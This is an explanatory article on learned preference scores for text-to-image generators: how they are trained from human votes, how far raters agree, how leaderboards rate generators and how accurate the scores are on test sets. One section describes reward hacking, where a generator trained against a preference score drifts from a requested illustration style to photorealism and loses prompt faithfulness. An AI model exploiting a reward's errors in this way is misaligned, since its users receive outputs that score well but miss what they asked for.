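# Learned preference scores for image generators: how well they track human judgement, and how they can be gamed

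## What is a learned preference score, and how is it made?

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current generators start with random noise and turn it into an image over a few dozen small steps, so the same prompt gives a different picture whenever the starting noise changes. Some of these pictures are much better than others, and developers want to know which. In practice, "better" mostly means that people would choose the picture.

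Researchers still treat human choice as the standard for every other measure, but asking people is slow and costs money. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), collecting 136,892 comparisons between pairs of images took two months and a professional annotation company. A single training run can require even more judgements, faster than any panel of raters could supply them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), training the generator FLUX.2-dev took 150 rounds of 1,152 new images each, and all of the roughly 173,000 images needed a grade.

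Developers collect human votes on images once, train a neural network to predict them, and use the network's output where collecting more votes would be impractical. The network is called a preference model, and the number it gives a prompt and image together is called a preference score.

### From votes to a number

PickScore, a widely used score, was trained on people's choices between pairs of images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where anyone could type a prompt and get two images. The user clicked the better one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the losing image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. The site recorded the prompt, the two images and the choice each time, and the training set held 583,747 of these records from 4,375 users.

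Other teams start from rankings. Xu and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine images for the same prompt from best to worst. Each pair in a ranking counts as one comparison, so a ranking of nine images without ties yields 36. This is an efficient way to collect pairs, although 36 comparisons from one person's ranking give a developer less information than 36 separate votes would.

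Half a million votes are too few to teach a network from scratch how images relate to text, so developers start with a backbone, a network that already links the two, and adjust it on the votes. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues chose a large version of CLIP. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the two lists are close together when the text describes the image. PickScore multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and scales the sum by a learned constant. The adjustment took less than an hour on eight graphics processors, so training a preference model of this size takes little compute once the votes have been collected.

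The votes contain no scores, however. Nobody told the website that an image was worth 20.5. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the two by turning the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers image A to image B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two images for the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. Training then adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices that people really made. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is for one comparison

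loss = −log P(chosen image preferred to rejected image)

and the training procedure averages it over the whole dataset. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, describe this as the standard way to build such models. Kirstain and colleagues used an equivalent form that also handles ties, with a target of one half for each image.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports PickScore scores of 20.52 and 20.03 for two generated portraits. The difference is 0.49, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.49)), or about 0.62, which predicts that 62% of people would choose the first portrait. If the pair were part of the training data, the loss would be 0.48 if the voter had chosen the first portrait and 0.97 if the voter had chosen the second. The less expected choice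 would also lead to a larger correction, because the loss would change with the score difference at a rate of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for the expected choice.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions. A raw score therefore means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a score from another preference model. For the same two portraits, ImageReward gave 0.79 and 0.51, HPSv2.1 gave 0.30 and 0.26, and MPS gave 9.23 and 7.55.

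The votes in the dataset do not establish whether an image made from one prompt should outscore an image made from another. The two images in a training pair share a prompt, so adding one constant to the scores of all images made from teapot prompts and another to those made from cathedral prompts would not change the loss. The network still scores both a good teapot and a mediocre cathedral, but which scores higher depends on how the network happens to generalise.

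The basic formula also treats every score as exact, even where people disagree about the images. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead have the network output a mean score and a spread for each image, then average the Bradley–Terry probability over the range of scores that both images' spreads allow. A doubtful vote on a close pair can then widen the spread instead of making the mean less accurate.

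### The main scores and the votes behind them

Unlike the others, the LAION aesthetic predictor fits average ratings directly, without comparisons or the Bradley–Terry formula. To pick good-looking pictures out of its LAION-5B collection, LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, trained small models to predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The input is CLIP's list of numbers for the image, and the first version was a linear model fitted to 5,000 rated images. A later version, whose code appears in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, has five layers, but the nonlinear steps between them are switched off, so it is still a weighted sum of CLIP's numbers. The predictor takes no prompt, so a photograph of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a cat.

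The later scores take both the prompt and the image as input. Besides ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3, they include HPSv2 and MPS. Wu, Hao and colleagues trained HPSv2 on rankings by contractors (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023), and *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes MPS. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a preference model in 2026 on the largest dataset in the group, votes from Arena. Arena is a leaderboard where a visitor enters a prompt, receives images from two unnamed generators and votes for one.

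| Score | Human judgements collected | Backbone | What the raters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor, first version | 5,000 rated images | CLIP, image side only | Rated how much they liked one image, from 1 to 10 |
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 comparisons | BLIP | Rated match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked 4 to 9 images |
| PickScore (2023) | 583,747 choices for training | CLIP-H | Clicked the image they preferred, or declared a tie |
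| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,090 comparisons | CLIP | Ranked images, weighing match with the prompt against visual appeal |
| MPS (2024) | 918,315 choices | CLIP | Gave preferences on aesthetics, match with the prompt, detail, and overall |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million comparisons | Qwen2-VL | Chose one of two images by aesthetics, match with the prompt and coherence |
| Arena preference model (2026) | About 5 million votes | Qwen3.6-27B | Chose between two images for their own prompt, without knowing the generators |

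The underlying models have changed as much as the datasets. Earlier scorers used CLIP and BLIP, fairly small networks that match images with text. Ma and colleagues argue that the features these networks extract are too coarse for fine judgements of preference. HPSv3 and the Arena model are built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can answer questions about them. To turn such a model into a scorer, Ban, Hsu and colleagues added one linear layer that converts the model's internal state, after it has processed the prompt and image, into a single number. They also slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images and added faint noise, to make the score less dependent on such surface properties.

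Preference scores also depend on what raters were asked to judge, so two models can score the same picture differently because their raters had different instructions. Mannering and colleagues compared these instructions across datasets. Pick-a-Pic told its users to click the image they "personally prefer". ImageReward's instructions named the match between image and text, fidelity and harmlessness, and gave personal taste the least weight of the datasets compared. The instructions behind the HPS scores mixed personal aesthetic appeal with prompt match and image quality. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the HPSv2 guidelines put image quality ahead of the match with the text.

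The prompts shown to raters affect what a score can learn about style. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues started from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion, and found it full of stock phrases. About 15% of the prompts named one fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contained "artstation", the name of an art website. Such phrases often contradicted one another, as when a prompt asked for a Renaissance oil painting that was also hyperrealistic. The team had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words. One prompt asked for the goddess Isis as high fantasy and as a Renaissance oil painting, in the manner of two named artists. The rewritten version asked only for a regal depiction of the goddess. These changes made the raters' job clearer and the comparison between generators fairer, but they probably also left HPSv2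 with fewer examples in which raters could judge whether an image followed a requested style.

Even with a detailed prompt, a vote records which image the voter preferred but not why. Su and colleagues point out that the two images in a pair usually differ in style, visual flaws and how well they follow the prompt, all at the same time. If the prettier image is also usually the more faithful one, a network can predict most votes from looks alone and never learn to check the prompt. MPS was an early attempt to separate these aspects. It is a single network trained on people's choices for each aspect, and it scores an image on a chosen aspect using only the relevant words of the prompt. The better-known scores still combine all the aspects into one number.

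A score also depends on the images that people compared. Pick-a-Pic drew on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an early form of Stable Diffusion XL and one photorealistic variant. HPSv3's dataset adds newer generators and real photographs, and each pair outside its Midjourney portion had between 9 and 19 annotators. Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs where annotator confidence exceeded 95%, so the network learned mainly from clear cases. The Arena votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. A developer who applies a 2023 score to a 2026 generator is using it on pictures unlike those the voters saw.

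### Scores that do not come from votes

CLIPScore is older than most preference scores, and people often confuse it with them because both can run on CLIP. It uses CLIP without further training on human votes, and measures the angle between the list of numbers CLIP produces for the image and the list it produces for the text. A high score means that the picture matches the description, so a plain or badly lit picture of the right thing can score higher than a beautiful picture of the wrong thing. PickScore starts with the same kind of network and trains it further on people's choices between images.

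A vision-language judge is a general model that reads an image and a text and compares or grades images on request. In the simplest version, the model answers one question. For VQAScore, as Abdel Magid and colleagues describe it, the question is whether the figure shows the text, and the score is the model's probability of answering "Yes". Su and colleagues do much the same but ask whether this is a good image of the prompt. Other researchers break the prompt into parts. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) use one model to turn each prompt into a list of yes/no questions and a second model to answer them from the image. The grade is the share of "yes" answers. If the image contains no dog, for example, a question about the dog's colour automatically counts as a failure. The judge they adopted agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 such questions.

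A judge can also compare two images side by side and write a verdict with reasons, which a typical preference model does not do. The order of the images can affect the verdict, so Ban, Hsu and colleagues ran their judge on each pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time.

A preference model is trained on votes and a judge is not, though both can use the same network. Ban, Hsu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the backbone of the Arena preference model and, without that training, as the judge that answered their checklists. The votes carry information about taste that a checklist writer may not have thought to ask about, along with any biases the voters had.

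### Four uses

Abdel Magid and colleagues describe four uses for these scores. The most familiar is comparing generators, where developers give each one the same prompts, score all the images and rank the generators by their average scores. Another is filtering data before a generator learns from it. LAION used its aesthetic predictor to select subsets of 8 million and 120 million images from LAION-5B, and Wu and colleagues report that the predictor was used in cleaning the data for Stable Diffusion.

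Developers also use scores to choose among finished outputs. In best-of-n selection, they generate n images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues generated images by varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases to the prompt, then kept the image with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred the selected images to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. A more forceful method leaves the generator unchanged but adjusts the starting noise step by step to raise the score. Finally, developers can train the generator itself to produce images that score higher, in which case the score is called a reward.

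A score that agrees well with people may not suit all four jobs, because errors affect each one differently. When a developer compares generators over hundreds of prompts, errors on single images largely cancel out, unless the score is biased towards a certain look that one generator produces more often. In best-of-n selection, even random errors matter, because the image with the highest score tends to be one that the scoring model has overrated, and this effect grows with n.

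Filtering applies one threshold to images of unrelated subjects, whose scores may not be comparable. The LAION predictor has an advantage here in principle, because its raters scored every image on the same ten-point scale. But when Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose real photographs for the HPSv3 dataset, they found that some categories, such as product pictures, scored lower overall, so they took the top 10% within each category. Their method also shows how one score can influence another, because an older aesthetic predictor helped select the photographs meant to mark the upper end of quality in the new preference dataset.

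Training a generator is the most demanding use of a preference score. Most votes compare images from different generators, and in HPSv2's dataset every pair does. During training, the score has to distinguish between images that one generator made for the same prompt, which often differ less and in other ways. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out a related mismatch, that preference models learn from pairs but then grade images one at a time. As the generator changes during training, it also produces kinds of images that voters never compared, and the scores for those images are extrapolations.

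Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps with HPSv3 as the only reward. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while prompt faithfulness, measured with their checklist, fell by about 14%. The size of the 33% rise is hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, but its direction is clear. HPSv3 may still be useful for ranking finished images, but in this run it worked poorly as the only training reward.

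In the worst version of this problem, called reward hacking, a generator raises its reward by exploiting the reward's errors, without making the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. This requires no intent, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward, whether that is a real improvement or an error in the scoring. Ban, Hsu and colleagues show a clear case from their own training of FLUX.2-dev, in which the reward combined a preference score with checklist scores. One prompt asked for a picture in the storybook style of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow. The generator produced an illustration in that style before training, but afterwards the picture had drifted towards photorealism, with the polish of a film still, and had lost the requested style.

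## What do people judge in an image, and how far do they agree?

Xu and colleagues compared generators on user prompts, including one for a portrait of a man who looks like a bulldog, in oil on canvas, by a named painter, dated 1883. A generator can fall short in several ways. The man may have seven fingers on one hand, or the picture may be correct but dull. It may also look like a studio photograph instead of a nineteenth-century painting, or show an actual bulldog.

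These failures concern different components of quality. Technical fidelity means freedom from errors such as extra fingers, blur and repeated body parts. Aesthetic appeal means how good the picture is to look at. Prompt faithfulness means that the image shows what the prompt asked for, in the requested style. A voter who compares two bulldog portraits may notice all of these, and may also be swayed by an attractive face, but can give only one overall vote.

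### How the components combine in one vote

A generator can be ahead on one component and behind on another. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues asked crowd workers to grade images from four generators from 1 to 5, once for fidelity and once for the match with the text. The generators used 1,000 photo captions as prompts. GLIDE scored higher than LAFITE on fidelity (2.56 to 1.77) but lower on the match with the text (2.96 to 3.73). A single vote between the two would depend on how much weight the voter gives each component.

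To find out how much different attributes matter to people's overall preference, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six attributes and then overall. Aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and visual flaws all correlated strongly with the overall choice, but object adherence, which is whether the image contains the objects named in the prompt, did not. The study suggests that object adherence may matter relatively little to people. However, the images came from 14 of the best open generators, so both images in most pairs may have contained the right objects, which would have given this attribute little chance to affect the choice. One person also gave all seven ratings for a pair, so a general liking for one image may have raised its ratings on every attribute.

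The correlation for style comes from fewer pairs than the others, because raters often marked style as "not relevant" when the prompt did not name one. People who thought one image had the better style usually preferred that image, but the correlation does not measure how much beauty they would give up to get the style they had asked for.

### What the raters were told

Pick-a-Pic voters judged images for their own prompts and had no list of criteria to follow. Kirstain and colleagues point out that a user's idea for an image may be incomplete, and the prompt may leave out some of its details. A vote can therefore favour an image for matching a wish that isn't in the prompt. Such votes are valuable information about what users want, but a preference model has only the prompt and the images to learn from.

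The contractors who ranked images for HPD v2, the dataset behind HPSv2, had written guidelines that put an image's looks ahead of its match with the prompt. Raters were to rely more on the prompt only when two images were about equally attractive. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the prompt is for a cat with two horns on its head. The first image has elf ears where the horns should be, and the second is blurred and badly malformed. Under the guidelines, the cat with elf ears ranks first.

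For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues ranked fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the text, unless an image matched the text clearly better and was only slightly worse on the other two. Their definition of fidelity included some beauty, since the top grade required "beautiful and coordinated pictures" as well as an absence of errors. Harmlessness could also conflict with a requested style. The guidelines counted an image as harmful if it caused psychological discomfort, but one prompt in the dataset asked for a horror image of a monster in a cave with dark lighting, so an image could be rated lower for being as disturbing as the prompt required.

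The same guidelines suggest that some raters may have known little about the styles they were judging. Many prompts named Western artists, and the raters worked with machine translations into Chinese. Raters who did not recognise a name could look it up with a search engine, or they could ignore that part of the prompt and judge the image as a whole if they thought it would not affect the score. About 27% of the prompts were in the category "Arts", so this was not rare.

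In the guideline for HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, Ma and colleagues told raters to consider fineness of detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and not to judge only by how well the image matched the text.

| Dataset | When looks and the prompt conflict | What helped raters judge a requested style |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | The voter decides | The voter wrote the prompt |
| ImageReward | Fidelity usually wins, unless the other image matches much better and is only slightly worse | Raters could search for an unfamiliar artist, or leave the name aside |
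| HPD v2 | Looks win, and the prompt decides between images of similar appeal | Raters could search for unfamiliar names, but ChatGPT had removed many style words |
| HPDv3 | Raters weigh several qualities and must not judge by the match alone | The guideline mentions artistry, but not the style that the prompt requests |

A score trained on these votes may rank an attractive picture in the wrong style above a plainer one in the right style. That ranking may correctly predict how the HPD v2 raters would have voted, but it is a failure if the developer wanted images that follow the prompt.

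Even "fidelity" can be defined in a way that penalises non-photographic styles. Otani and colleagues defined it as how much an image looks like a real photograph, which suited their photographic captions but would give a flawless watercolour a low score. They say artwork may need other criteria, such as likability and aesthetics.

### How often raters agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This study is the usual source for the claim that people agree on about 65% of pairs. However, it used a small set of prompts and images made in 2022 and early 2023, and agreement depends heavily on which images people compare.

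People agree much more often about large differences in image quality than about small ones. Ten people ranked every group of images in the HPD v2 test set, and Wu and colleagues report agreement separately for each pair of generators. Raters agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, version 1.4. The lowest agreement for any pair of generators was 61.6%.

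A simple average over all 45 pairings in that table is about 78%. Ma and colleagues, however, report an average "convergence" of 59.9% for HPD v2 and 76.5% for their own HPDv3. The two figures for HPD v2 are so far apart that the teams probably measured agreement differently, so the 76.5% should not be compared with Wu and colleagues' percentages. Part of the gain in HPDv3 also comes from how Ma and colleagues chose their raters, since people who pass the same test of taste will tend to agree with one another. Twenty professional artists had judged 600 pairs, and candidates could join only if they gave the artists' answer on at least 16 out of 20 of those pairs.

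Many studies report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means raters agree no more than they would by chance, and a kappa of one means they agree completely. If two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so raters who agree on 65% of pairs have a kappa of 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, has a similar scale.

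Annotators can agree much more when the question is narrower. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), they judged only how well images matched the prompt. Each image pair had one image that matched and one that didn't but was more typical of its subject. Kappa averaged 0.68 across pairs of annotators, with a range of 0.41 to 0.87. The researchers built the image pairs to have a correct answer, so agreement on ordinary image pairs would probably be lower even with the same question.

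Agreement also depends on the prompts. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compared whole grids of images instead of single ones. Kappa for the raters' grades was 0.57 and 0.58 on two collections of image captions, but only 0.33 on a third collection, called Prompts. Two of the three annotators still agreed at least as often on Prompts as on the captions, so the low kappa does not rule out a common view. It partly reflects how kappa treats grades and chance agreement.

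### Noise, expertise and taste

People may disagree because they were careless, understood the question differently, or like different things. Wu and colleagues write in the HPD v2 documentation that it is usually hard to tell noise from a difference in aesthetic standards. Better procedures can reduce noise, but they won't remove real differences in taste.

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from the main computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022, and found that human evaluation procedures had been poor for years. Only 20 of the papers included any human evaluation. Ten asked people to choose the best image, nine asked for a ranking and three used a numerical scale. Of the 20, 18 gave the number of images, but only four gave the number of ratings per image and none reported how far the raters agreed, so readers could not tell whether a reported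 win reflected a shared judgement or a few hasty ratings.

They then tested how much the procedure matters, using 100 real photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion. With general questions and labels, alpha was 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for the match with the text. More specific questions, such as whether the image looked real or AI-generated, raised alpha to 0.39 and 0.26.

Choosing better raters helped too. Workers who had only a good record of past tasks answered in a median of 12 seconds and reached an alpha of 0.11 for fidelity. Workers with the platform's "Master" status took 25 seconds and reached 0.53. The faster group also rated the same generated images higher for fidelity, averaging 3.81 against the Masters' 2.65. So careless rating can inflate a generator's scores as well as add random errors.

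Agreement still fell on harder prompts. With Masters only, alpha for fidelity was 0.41 on photo captions and 0.13 on DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts with rare words, misspellings and long descriptions. Otani and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to grade images that have failed badly. A score's accuracy on photographs of everyday objects may therefore poorly predict its accuracy on unusual requests.

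It is unclear whether experts would agree more, because papers use the word "expert" loosely. In a comparison of datasets, Wu and colleagues list their annotators as experts, but elsewhere they describe them as average annotators without training in art. The "human experts" in the Pick-a-Pic study were friends and colleagues of its authors. They scored 68.0% when predicting the choices of users who had written their own prompts. Random guessing would score 56.8% under the study's scoring rule, which gives half a point for some ties. Much of the gap between the experts' score and 100% may come from things that only the user knew.

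In a more direct comparison by Xu and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another on 71.2% of pairs, and annotators agreed with one another on 65.3%. The researchers' figure had a spread of 11 points, so the difference is uncertain. The researchers may have shared a standard, but they agreed with annotators on only 65.3% of pairs, the same rate as annotators with one another.

The professional artists who judged pairs for HPDv3 reached 80% agreement, but their pairs are not comparable with those in ImageReward. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared AI researchers' ratings with college students' and found correlations between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the attribute, and kappa between 0.34 and 0.70. None of these comparisons tested whether artists and untrained raters differ in judging a requested style, where training should matter most. An art historian and a casual user may find the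 same picture equally pretty, but probably only the historian will notice that it looks nothing like the named painter's work.

A researcher can separate taste from noise by asking each person to rate the same pictures twice. A difference between two people reflects individual taste if both repeat their earlier ratings, and is at least partly noise if their ratings change. Hönekopp (2006) used this method with faces in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* and found over three experiments that individual taste affected ratings of attractiveness about as strongly as shared taste did. Averaging over many raters removes individual taste along with noise, so a stable average does not show that the raters agree. Psychologists had mostly assumed that standards of facial beauty were largely shared because such averages are stable.

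How much people agree depends on the subject. *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people's preferences were more alike for faces and natural landscapes than for architecture and works of art. Neither study used generated images. If the pattern carries over, a preference score will predict votes on landscape photographs better than votes on paintings, and collecting more data from more people will not remove the difference.

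### The agreement ceiling

Because people disagree, no score can predict every vote. The agreement ceiling is the highest pairwise accuracy any score could reach, and agreement between raters limits it.

Take one pair of images, and let m be the share of people who prefer the more popular image. Two people chosen at random agree if they both choose the popular image or both choose the other one, so

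agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

A score doesn't take into account who is voting, so the best it can do is pick the more popular image in every pair. It then matches a single vote with probability m, the share of people who prefer that image. However, researchers usually report only the average agreement over many pairs, and different mixtures of easy and hard pairs can produce the same average.

Suppose two people agree on 65% of pairs on average. People might be unanimous on 30% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 70%, which gives an agreement of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%. A perfect score would then match 65% of the votes, because it gets all the unanimous pairs right and half of the others. Alternatively, every pair might split people about 77% to 23%. Agreement is again 65%, because 0.774² + 0.226² is about 0.65, but a perfect score would match 77% of the votes.

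All other mixtures fall between these two. If a is the average agreement, the ceiling lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The square root makes the best possible accuracy rise more and more slowly as agreement increases. At the same average agreement, a mixture of very clear pairs and pairs that split people evenly therefore gives a lower ceiling than pairs that are all moderately clear. For Xu and colleagues' figure of 65.3%, the ceiling is between 65.3% and about 78%, depending on the mixture. A score that matches 65% of such votes may be as good as possible or may have 12 points left to gain, and we can't tell which from the average agreement alone.

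The ceiling also depends on which images are compared. In HPD v2, it is between 65% and 78% for comparisons between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, and between 93% and 96% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE. A test with many lopsided pairs therefore makes every score look good. The lower range is probably more relevant to training, where all the images come from one generator.

A score can match a person's votes more often than another person would, even if it detects nothing that people miss. In the example where every pair splits 77 to 23, a second rater matches the first only 65% of the time, because either rater may hold the minority view. The score always picks the majority choice, so it matches 77% of the time. When a paper describes a score as better than humans at predicting preferences, this may be the only advantage the score has.

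These limits apply to single votes. If the test compares the score with the majority of several raters, the ceiling can be much higher. When every pair splits 77 to 23, the majority of three raters picks the popular choice 87% of the time, and the majority of nine picks it about 97% of the time. But when the disputed pairs are true coin flips, the ceiling stays at 65% however many raters vote. Asking more people about each pair can therefore show which case is closer to the truth. A score that used information about the individual voter could also exceed the ceiling, since it could predict individual taste as well as shared taste.

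### How leaderboards turn votes into ratings

A voting leaderboard such as Arena collects many single votes and ranks generators instead of images. It usually reports an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of votes that one generator wins against the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where one unit of Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 Elo points.

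In the original method, each vote moves both ratings by an amount proportional to how unexpected the result was. If a vote can move a rating by at most 32 points, a generator with a 100-point lead gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat, and its opponent's rating moves the other way. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the votes, so leaderboard operators may prefer to fit all the ratings to all the votes at once.

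A ranking can be precise even when voters often disagree. If a generator wins 640 of 1,000 independent votes, its true win rate is probably between 61% and 67%, a lead of about 78 to 123 Elo points. Different groups of people can also produce similar rankings. Parthasarathy and colleagues computed ratings from the overall choices of their AI researchers, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with those of ImgSys, a much larger public voting leaderboard.

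The 64% is ambiguous in the same way as the agreement ceiling. The stronger generator may be slightly better on every prompt, or it may be far better at photographs and worse at everything else, in which case its rating would depend on how many visitors asked for photographs. A single rating cannot show both how good a generator is at photographs and how good it is at everything else.

A visitor's vote has some advantages for judging style, because the visitor votes blind and knows what kind of picture they wanted. Votes on thousands of prompts that ask for a style can show whether users who make these requests tend to prefer one generator's pictures.

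The votes cannot show that the style is right. The visitor gives no reason, sees no example of the requested style, and may decide in a few seconds. Even the raters for HPDv3, who had passed a test, averaged 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on the two pairs for which Ma and colleagues give times, and the fastest took about one second. That is long enough to notice a malformed hand or strong colours, but hardly long enough to check brushwork against the work of an illustrator whom the visitor may know only by name. If a generator answers such a request with a glossy, photorealistic picture and wins, the vote accurately records that visitor's preference, and the leaderboard counts it the same as a win for a faithful imitation.

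## How well do the scores predict which image people prefer?

Researchers test a preference score on pairs of images that people have already voted on, and count how often the image people chose gets the higher score. This percentage is the score's pairwise accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. HPSv2 got 83% of pairs right in one published test and 55% in another. Most of that difference comes from the tests using different pairs, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which generators made the images and how the researchers chose the pairs.

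### The early test sets

Developers usually first test a score on votes held out from its training data. On these tests, ImageReward's accuracy is 65.1%, PickScore's is 70.5%, HPSv3's is 76.9% and HPSv2's is 83.3%. These figures can't be used to rank the scores, because each comes from a different set of images. Ma and colleagues ran the main scores on all four test sets. The table gives the accuracies in percent, with each score's result on its own test set in bold.

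| Score | HPDv3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | **65.1** |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | **70.5** | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | **83.3** | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | **76.9** | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

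HPSv2 and ImageReward are almost equally accurate on ImageReward's pairs. HPSv2's much higher accuracy on its own test set is therefore largely due to easier pairs, many of which compare a good generator with a weak one. All the preference models choose the image people preferred in between 61.6% and 67.5% of ImageReward's pairs. Raters agreed with one another about as often, so the best models may already be close to the highest accuracy that rater agreement allows.

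The aesthetic predictor is a useful check because it never receives the prompt. It gets 76.8% on HPD v2, more than ImageReward, which does receive the prompt. HPD v2 raters were told to put looks first, and a score can evidently predict most of their votes without checking whether the image matches the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, where people voted on their own prompts, the same predictor gets 56.8%, which is what guessing would score under Kirstain and colleagues' scoring rule. Ma and colleagues appear to have used that rule.

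On HPDv3, whose images come partly from newer generators, the older preference models predict the preferred image between 58.6% and 65.6% of the time. HPSv3 does far better, but it was trained on votes collected under the same guideline as the test votes. Its results on the other test sets are more informative, although its training data may include other datasets too, because Ma and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs and HPDv3 has only 1.17 million.

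HPSv3's improvement depended on a larger network as well as more votes. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP under the same conditions as HPSv3, it reached 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below HPSv2. A small version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and a version more than three times as large reached 76.9%. HPSv3 predicts a spread as well as a mean score for each image, but this contributed little, since the larger network reached 76.3% with the ordinary loss.

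### Newer generators

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 text-to-image pairs, made with more recent generators, for *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. The generators include Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and several of Google's Imagen and Gemini models. Before people voted, nine vision-language judges compared the images in each pair, once in each order. The team discarded every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, because such easy pairs would be of little use for telling scores apart.

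Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generator had made which image. The team dropped pairs on which the annotators differed widely, had no clear preference or tied. About half the pairs remained, and the annotators agreed on these 95.3% of the time. The majority choice counted as the correct answer for each pair.

| Scorer | Kind | Pairs right (%) |
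|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between image and text | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7 |
| VQAScore | Match between image and text | 58.3 |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6 |
| UnifiedReward | Preference model | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language judge | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Vision-language judge | 64.1 |
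| GPT-5 | Vision-language judge | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vision-language judge | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vision-language judge | 74.4 |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about three points either way. PickScore, UnifiedReward and HPSv3 are therefore too close to rank, but GPT-5 and the two Gemini judges are clearly ahead of them.

The team's selection of pairs affects how to read these numbers. Removing disputed pairs raised the highest accuracy a score could reach, so disagreement between people explains few of the errors. The team also removed easy pairs, which lowered the scores' actual accuracy, and HPSv3 would probably get more than 60% of ordinary pairs right. The selection may also have slightly favoured Gemini 3 Pro, because the panel of nine included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, and the test therefore lacks many pairs that were easy for those two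 models.

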